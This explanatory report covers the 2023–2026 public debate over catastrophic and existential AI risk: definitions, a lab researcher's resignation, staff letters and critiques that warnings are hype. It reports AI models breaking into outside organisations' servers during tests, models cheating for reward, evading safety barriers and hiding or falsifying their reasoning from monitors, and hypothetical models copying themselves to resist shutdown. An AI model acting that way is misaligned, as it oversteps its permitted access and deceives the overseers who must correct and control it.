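# How catastrophic risks from advanced AI are debated by developers, researchers, journalists and the public

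## Who debates catastrophic AI risk, and where

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Mathematicians raised the possibility in the 1950s. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement about it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted the remark in a week when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds.

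People on all sides say there has been no thorough public argument about catastrophic AI risk, even though the technology's builders talk like this. *Existential Risk?*, a sceptical letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI in 2023, asked for "a real conversation about the realistic risks". On LessWrong, a forum where many of the most worried people write, *AI 185 preference cascade* expressed relief at the events of September 2026: "Finally, everyone is actually saying the thing, out loud." *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a study that takes neither side, observes that opposing experts "seem to talk past each other".

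The sceptic wants people to talk less about extinction and more about nearer dangers, while the LessWrong writer wants people to admit in public what they already think, so a debate could satisfy one and not the other.

### The terms

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and people can still recover from it. They give the 1918 influenza as one example. Other writers set different thresholds. An existential risk allows no recovery because it involves human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, would limit the term to extinction because that is what most speakers mean by it. They also found that writers on both sides of the debate switch between terms. Joy Buolamwini,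 a critic of the focus on extinction, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without noting the change, and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. AGI timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Insiders use p(doom) to mean a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected some of these estimates. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said 10% to 25%, and Yann LeCun,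 the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. But some speakers mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so part of the spread may come from these different definitions, though nobody can say how much.

AI could cause disaster through misuse, accident or loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harm, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help in making a virus more contagious. In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI program running an electricity grid might misread a fault and black out a region. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, such as a program that copies itself to computers its developers cannot reach and keeps running after they try to shut it down.

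Experts classify AI risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse. Grey and Segerie see accidents as worsening every other risk, and add a category of systemic risks, such as a slow concentration of power, that no single person or system causes.

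Whether a real incident counts as loss of control depends on how the phrase is defined. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic said that three of its own models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The July cases seem to fall short of that, since both companies were able to pause some of their tests and did so. Some observers also pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In the everyday sense of the phrase, the break-ins would probably count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that much of the writing on the subject never explains what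 control is. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control, but their evidence stops before December 2025.

### The four groups

Developers are the people who build advanced AI at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They speak in company essays, interviews, posts on the social platform X and occasionally resignation letters. They can see unreleased models and tests that went wrong, which people outside the labs can't.

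Developers also have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Axios reported that the sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Employees who speak out may lose money. The Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off that month's argument told Axios that he left two months before his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). Yet many outsiders read Hubinger's warning as "fear marketing" for the coming share sale. People therefore cite the same financial interest to explain both why developers keep quiet and why they speak up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that vested interests, mostly financial, bias the whole discussion through motivated reasoning and groupthink. That may well be so, but a listener still can't tell whether the bias exaggerates the risk or plays it down. Developers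 also differ among themselves. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* reports that more than 1,000 employees of top AI companies asked the US government in the summer of 2026 to pace development.

Most researchers who publish papers on AI work outside the frontier labs. They debate risk in journals, conferences, expert assessments and surveys. They can test released models and read what the labs choose to publish, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information. To study dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. They stand to gain or lose funding, reputation and the attention of governments, and they have a better chance of all three when the risk they worry about is in the headlines. Researchers and developers overlap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI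 were among the reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, and several signatories of the 2023 statement were both academics and company scientists.

Journalists cover the debate in news reports, broadcasts and podcasts. They rely on documents, interviews and company disclosures, and few of them can test a claim about an unreleased model. Frightening stories attract an audience, but journalists lose trust when they get a story wrong. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, thought the resigning researcher was well placed to describe what people inside the labs believe but much less well placed to predict human extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complained that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between the two.

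The public takes part in the debate mostly through opinion polls. People see AI through the products they use and the news they read. Some sign public statements, such as a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which had gathered 134,015 signatures on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks. The public would suffer in any catastrophe, but it has more immediate concerns too. According to Axios, Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Most people cannot check what the experts say. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* (2026), the writer Craig Oliver, who says he is no expert, describes seeing little choice but to believe them, and then noticing that Londoners were carrying on as usual.

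### From early warnings to the front pages

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. The present argument took shape in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how such machines could threaten humanity, and the physicist Stephen Hawking joined the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell in a public warning. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all." Some leading figures in the field dismissed such fears. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI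 for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

The people who warn about AI's dangers are often the same people who build it, and the field's history partly explains why. According to a 2023 article in the Oman Observer, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early voice on AI risk, played a key role in the creation of both OpenAI and DeepMind, and many people from the community around him went to work there. They believed that understanding AI's dangers put them in the best position to build it.

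On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The risks it cited ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the labs did not pause.

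Ten weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft and Google and professors at Chinese universities also signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

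According to the statement's preamble, severe risks are hard to talk about, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. But the statement is so short that it gives no probability, date or mechanism and calls for no specific action. The pause letter, by contrast, made a specific demand, and anyone could see whether the labs met it.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a malicious person using AI would be dangerous much sooner than a rogue machine, and that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to gain power from the rules they proposed. They added that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once, and that if they thought the danger lay further off, more urgent harms should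 come first.

Discussion of the subject had faded by March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote on a podcast page, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), "Collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world." It resumed less than six months later. The July break-ins had already drawn attention, and the resigning researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. PBS News Hour opened its programme with the story. Within days, Amodei and Altman were both saying that the industry should slow down.

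### What a serious debate would need

A study by Koçak and colleagues offers some help in identifying what makes a debate serious, since an audience of 100 million is not enough. They used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, into five types of premise: present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. They then set aside any disagreement that would disappear if a deeper one were settled.

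About 40% of the remaining disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts and 11% values. Present facts made up 39% of what the speakers talked about but only 19% of what they disagreed about. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a failure. The sample covers only one podcast's guests, and language models did the sorting, though two human coders checked the arguments of thirty speakers. If the pattern holds more widely, evidence could narrow much of the disagreement, which would be less likely if it were mainly about values.

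For that to happen, the participants would need shared definitions. About 40% of the definitions in the podcast arguments went unstated. When two people quote a p(doom) without saying what they mean by doom, their estimates don't show whether they disagree.

They would also need to make claims that someone can check. Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% and has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". No event short of the catastrophe itself could show that figure to be wrong. Amodei's warning of September 2026 is easier to check. He said that a swarm of AI agents, programs that act on their own, might be able to take over the internet in six months to a year. But he added that companies might prevent this by spending more time on safeguards. If the year passes without a takeover, his supporters can credit the safeguards and his critics can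 say there was never any danger.

Developers control access to the evidence this debate requires. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins themselves, which is to their credit, but everyone else depends on what they decide to disclose. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

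Finally, each side would have to answer the other's objections. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any academic work that stated the popular arguments against extinction risk rigorously enough to test them, a year and a half after those arguments had appeared widely in opinion pages. The dilemma that Lazar and colleagues posed in 2023 still deserves a reply and may be more pressing now. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance, but that view is hard to attribute to someone who gives odds for the next ten years.

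The four requirements do not include agreement, so a debate could meet all of them without changing LeCun's or Yampolskiy's views. Koçak and colleagues think that a clear map of a dispute can help bystanders and policymakers even when the disputants never change their minds.

Participants explain the debate's limits in four ways. Some hold that developers say less in public than they believe, because speaking candidly can lose them money, work or influence. Others regard the warnings themselves as hype or a distraction. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. A third view is that AI is an ordinary technology and that talk of extinction is too speculative to debate usefully. The fourth is that the public hears the warnings but will not engage with them.

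## The view that AI developers say less in public than they believe

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". In one post, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he heard the same people express fear in private.

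If this view is right, the best-informed people in the debate are more worried about catastrophic risks than they say in public. A politician who relies on what chief executives tell reporters would underestimate that worry, and critics would be wrong to accuse the labs of exaggerating, because the labs would be understating their concern.

Coxon called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate to the pressure around it, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call it fake. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*), whereas he said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes and race anyway. People who have not taken in a danger have no fear of it to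 hide, so on his account the hidden fear would seem to be mainly at Anthropic, where he had worked for four months.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Hubinger replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct, and in the same post put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that, as a general rule, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reprinted the post. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that a third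 Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

More statements followed over the next two days, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected them. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

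The current employees gave their names and still had jobs to lose, so their replies arguably carry more weight than the resignation. Marks's remark about seniority supports Coxon most, because if concern rises with rank, the most worried people in the industry include those who give interviews.

But the replies are much better evidence that researchers are afraid than that developers soften their wording in public. Axios and Fortune quote none of the three Anthropic researchers describing an executive who told a reporter one thing and a colleague another. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Someone who puts the odds at 1% and someone who puts them at 50% can also both honestly say "could". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI joined in, calling the pace of progress "frankly terrifying", but he said he did not know what probability he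 would give to literal extinction.

The replies also don't show how common the fear is, because people who agreed with Coxon had a reason to post, while colleagues who thought he was exaggerating could stay out of it. The LessWrong writer who welcomed the week's events saw a preference cascade, in which people admit what they have long believed once they see others doing so. Lichtenberg raises a less flattering possibility, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true. The two look much the same from outside, and telling them apart would require a record of what lab staff thought before 8 September.

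### What staff had already said in July

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They thought AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict how this would affect the speed of progress. In a sentence quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

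On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of these first-day signatories and OpenAI 330. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Coxon and Hubinger both signed. At least some of the researchers had already spoken publicly when Zeteo asked in September what had taken them so long. Wolfe, whom Zeteo listed among those coming "out of the woodwork", had left a long public comment under the July letter. He warned that AI improving itself might outpace human oversight, and that many experts thought an explosive acceleration plausible within two years.

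The comments allow a rare comparison between what people sign together and what they write alone. The letter opens by describing the better future that AI could help create and adds that "that outcome is not guaranteed". Leo Gao of OpenAI signed this but wrote in his comment that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to survive. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety testing at Meta, compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against it and wrote that "you will just lose".

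The statement's public wording is in a sense softer than what some signatories believe, because it had to be mild enough for all of them to sign. Other signatories were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. Some of what outsiders take for restraint may therefore be a normal result of writing a statement for people who disagree.

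The letter is also weak evidence of staff defying their employers. Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the next day.

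Nearly a quarter of the letter's first 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names, even though chief executives signed it too. It is hard to find a better measure of how reluctant lab employees are to speak openly. Their reasons are unknown, but some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

### Reasons to hold back

Developers have several reasons to speak more mildly than they think, and one is competition. A researcher who thinks the technology is dangerous may also think that a less careful company will build it anyway. Quitting would then achieve little and might give that company the lead, so the researcher stays and tries to make their employer's models safer. Marks gave roughly this explanation of why companies keep building, citing commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. But a stark public warning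 is awkward for someone who stays, because anyone can ask why they are still doing the work. Executives also have to answer that question for investors, customers and new recruits.

Competition is a better explanation for why people keep building AI than for why they keep quiet about their fears. A lab that is afraid to slow down alone needs its rivals to slow down too, and it is unlikely to persuade them or the government if it hides its fears. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, in both China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down.

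Money is a simpler motive. Lab employees often receive part of their pay in shares that become theirs only after a set period. Someone whose warnings help bring about a ban, or frighten investors before a share sale, may shrink their own savings. Drake Thomas of Anthropic denied that this governs what he says. He wrote on X that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Zeteo's writers wondered whether they would still do it once Anthropic's share sale had brought in billions.

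Contracts once gave departing OpenAI staff a more direct reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they already owned. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. In June a group that included several former OpenAI employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. According to a report in The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, they said that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much because those laws mostly protect people who report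 crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

These terms affect employees much more than the executives who approve them. They could explain why a researcher stays silent or states a fear without disclosing the test result behind it, but not why a chief executive chooses mild words in an interview, which is a large part of what Coxon alleged. The September replies suggest that fear of reprisal was not universal by 2026, since current employees criticised their employers' readiness in front of millions of readers. Hinton, by contrast, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, as Lichtenberg recalls.

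A more likely reason for executives to hold back is that they don't want to sound absurd. Amodei more or less said so in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* urged people to discuss AI risk carefully and to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating the subject in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable. He wrote that during the worries of 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought it clear even then that a backlash would follow. Someone who believes that alarming language backfires will choose sober words on purpose. Coxon would call that couching one's phrasing. Amodei could answer that he announced the policy in public and that he is still describing a serious risk when he does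 so calmly.

Loyalty to their company probably keeps some developers quiet too, though the evidence is thin. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, he said in the same sentence that it was trying its best. Coxon described to Axios what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia inside the labs about OpenAI and China. People who see their own company as the responsible one might well hesitate to damage it, but nobody quoted in these reports admits to keeping quiet for that reason.

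### What outsiders cannot inspect

A gap between developers' private and public views can also open because they work with models months before the public sees them, even if no one chooses softer words. Nolan reports that OpenAI told reporters in September it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public release. If staff grow more frightened as they test such a system, the public evidence won't fully explain their fear. They can say they are afraid but may not be free to publish the reason, so listeners hear only a vague warning. Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also said it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

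In November, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

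The sources gave some technical reasons. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded when it passes a test. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, and sometimes get around safety barriers to do it. Researchers used to watch for this by having models write out their reasoning step by step. The sources said the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought these problems could be solved, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

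Mills's article is the best evidence that staff worry about more than their companies have disclosed. It has two dozen sources, which is a lot for one article, and they describe specific failures. But Mills does not name the sources or say how many share each opinion, so "many employees" could mean a large minority or nearly everyone.

Her sources also complicate Coxon's account. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety. Marks had said that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers and the employees meant chief executives, or if executives are frightened but carry on regardless. But if the employees are right about their bosses, some executives sound calm in public because they are calm.

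In the replies Mills printed, the companies did not dispute the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson pointed to a recent delay in pretraining a model, which allowed more time for security work.

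In October 2026, Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. Coxon made a milder request of his former colleagues, asking them to consider whether to put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Departures might free more people to talk, but they would also remove the employees who are best placed to see what the next model does and who seem to be the sort who talk to reporters.

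### What chief executives say openly

The strong version of the view, that lab leaders hide their fear of catastrophe, is hard to reconcile with what they publish. Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

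Altman made similar statements. In July he told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August he announced new safety practices, after OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. It also reported that he recalled an old promise to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders warned that AI was quickly entering a frightening phase that people might not be able to control.

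Estimates of the risk aren't evidence of a hidden fear either. Amodei has publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% to 25%, and Hubinger's range also starts at about 10%, although they may be estimating different outcomes or periods. Amodei may privately believe the chance is higher, but nobody has produced a higher private estimate from him.

Executives and their worried staff clearly differ over how to respond to the danger. Coxon wrote that avoiding a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He rejected the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, writing of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He added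 that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely.

Hubinger's statement that there is no plan yet does not strictly contradict the November essay's claim that the problem is soluble, since he is saying that his company has not solved it. But someone who read only the essay would probably be more reassured than someone who read Hubinger's post. If developers understate anything in public, it may be how unprepared they are, more than how bad the outcome could be.

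What developers emphasize also varies with their audience, and some of that variation is visible in public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that while Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf accepted that the concern might be genuine but objected to letting the leading company decide how fast AI development should go.

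Anthropic denies that it says less in public than it believes. It has "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and its "unprecedented risks", a spokesperson said in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. The claim of transparency is fair, given how much Amodei has published, but the appeal to safeguards is weaker because Anthropic had abandoned a unilateral commitment in the same policy in February, according to The Next Web. OpenAI declined to comment on the resignation to three news outlets, paddo reports.

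### The missing instances

Coxon's critics asked for proof. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had shared no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders disregarding a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She said that companies could not correct negligence that nobody had specified, and she expected "terrible policy" to result. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, observed that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public.

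The critics are right about the claim about private speech. Coxon did not name any executives or quote any conversations. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. He spent only four months at the company according to Axios, or six weeks according to some critics.

The critics wanted evidence of misconduct, but Coxon did not quite allege misconduct. A company's leaders can talk more calmly to reporters than to each other without the company breaking any rule or being negligent. Forlini also wrote that Coxon did not say what people should do, but he did suggest a temporary ban, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reported. She was more willing than Lorenz to see some good in his vagueness. If the first person to speak up offers no documents, she suggested, others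 may feel able to follow without having to prove their claims. That may help explain the replies, but it also means that each new speaker adds a sincere opinion and very little that an outsider can check.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the July letter, says he believes that everyone he knows who signed it meant it. He suspects that people look for ulterior motives partly because they are disturbed by the idea that insiders really do think things are this serious.

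Coxon's finances have also been cited as evidence of his sincerity, and some accounts have oversimplified them. Anthropic's shares vest after six months and he left after four, so he never owned the shares he is said to have given up. He lost the prospect of owning some two months later, which may have been worth a great deal. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and that seems correct. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, and OpenAI was preparing its own share sale. Forlini praised him for backing his words with his money and did not mention the OpenAI holding. It is hard to say which way that holding would bias him. He could profit if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, as those who call such warnings marketing believe, but he would probably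 lose money if his warning led to the ban he suggested.

### How to measure the gap

Almost everything known about private opinion in the labs comes from people who chose to speak, whether on X, in an open letter or to a reporter. An anonymous survey of all staff at one or more labs would be much better evidence, provided that its questions specified an outcome and a date, such as human extinction by 2036. It would also need to record respondents' seniority, so that researchers could test Marks's claim against what Mills's sources said about executives.

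A survey could also measure reticence directly. Researchers would randomly divide the staff into two groups and ask both the same questions. They would tell one group that its answers would be published with names attached, and promise the other anonymity. Because the groups were random, any sizeable difference in their answers would be an estimate of how much people hold back in public.

Some employees might not trust the promise of anonymity, with good reason if their employer ran the survey. Social scientists use list experiments for such cases. Half the respondents see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think AI is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference implies that about 40% hold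 the sensitive belief, though no individual has revealed it. The method needs many respondents because small groups can differ by that much by chance, so it would suit a survey of a whole company better than one of its dozen top executives.

Documents would be more useful for studying executives. Emails, board papers and internal messages carry dates, so a researcher could compare what a chief executive wrote to colleagues with what they told the press that week. A fair comparison would have to include the weeks in which the two matched, because documents selected by a leaker or a lawyer would tend to show the worst cases.

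Share prospectuses could offer partial evidence of what AI developers believe. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus describing the risks to its business, and Nolan suggests that for Anthropic and OpenAI these might include existential ones. Executives can face legal trouble for leaving out a material risk but very little for listing too many, so a prospectus might mention extinction only because a lawyer was being cautious. Leaving it out would be better evidence of what the company believes.

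The other source is the outside evaluators to whom Amodei promised "employee-like access" at Anthropic. They had begun work by November. They are there to check safety practices and report incidents, and nobody has asked them to compare private opinions with public ones. But they will see test results that the public does not, and they could say whether the company's published account of its models leaves out what most alarms its staff.

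The 867 people who signed the July letter by name on its first day would be the easiest group to survey, but the least useful on their own, because they had already decided to speak publicly. A researcher would learn more from colleagues who signed anonymously and those who did not sign.

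## The view that extinction warnings are hype or a distraction

Many critics think AI companies talk about extinction too much. Coxon insisted in his resignation posts that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The communication professor Michael Serazio replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warning could be sincere and still help to sell AI.

People who call the warnings hype or a distraction may be making any of three claims. One is that the warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Another is that they encourage rules that only the largest companies can afford to meet. The third is that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Critics often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a company's warnings could impress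 investors without leading to any law that helps the company, and warnings from a professor with no product to sell could still draw legislators' attention away from current harms.

### Who makes each claim

After AI executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing." He reasoned that if AI is powerful enough to end humanity, businesses and agencies will fear being left behind without it, and politicians will hesitate to regulate it in case China gets ahead. Serazio applies the same reasoning to investors, who have put so much money into AI that only an enormously powerful technology could justify it. The technology critic Paris Marx says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that the companies want people to believe in the danger so that they can profit.

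Richard Seymour prefers "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves vast investment. But he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Calo and Serazio also treat marketing as an effect of the warnings, largely separate from whether the people giving them are honest. Calo counts some of the 2023 signatories as friends and mentors and thinks most of them are genuinely worried, and Serazio says the warnings help the sale whether or not anyone intends it.

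The incumbency claim is just as old. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues compared the executives who signed the statement to people who want to profit from bringing fire "and be trusted as the firefighters". Lawyers and economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Companies that call early for regulation may then help write it, and so "convert public fears into private moats".

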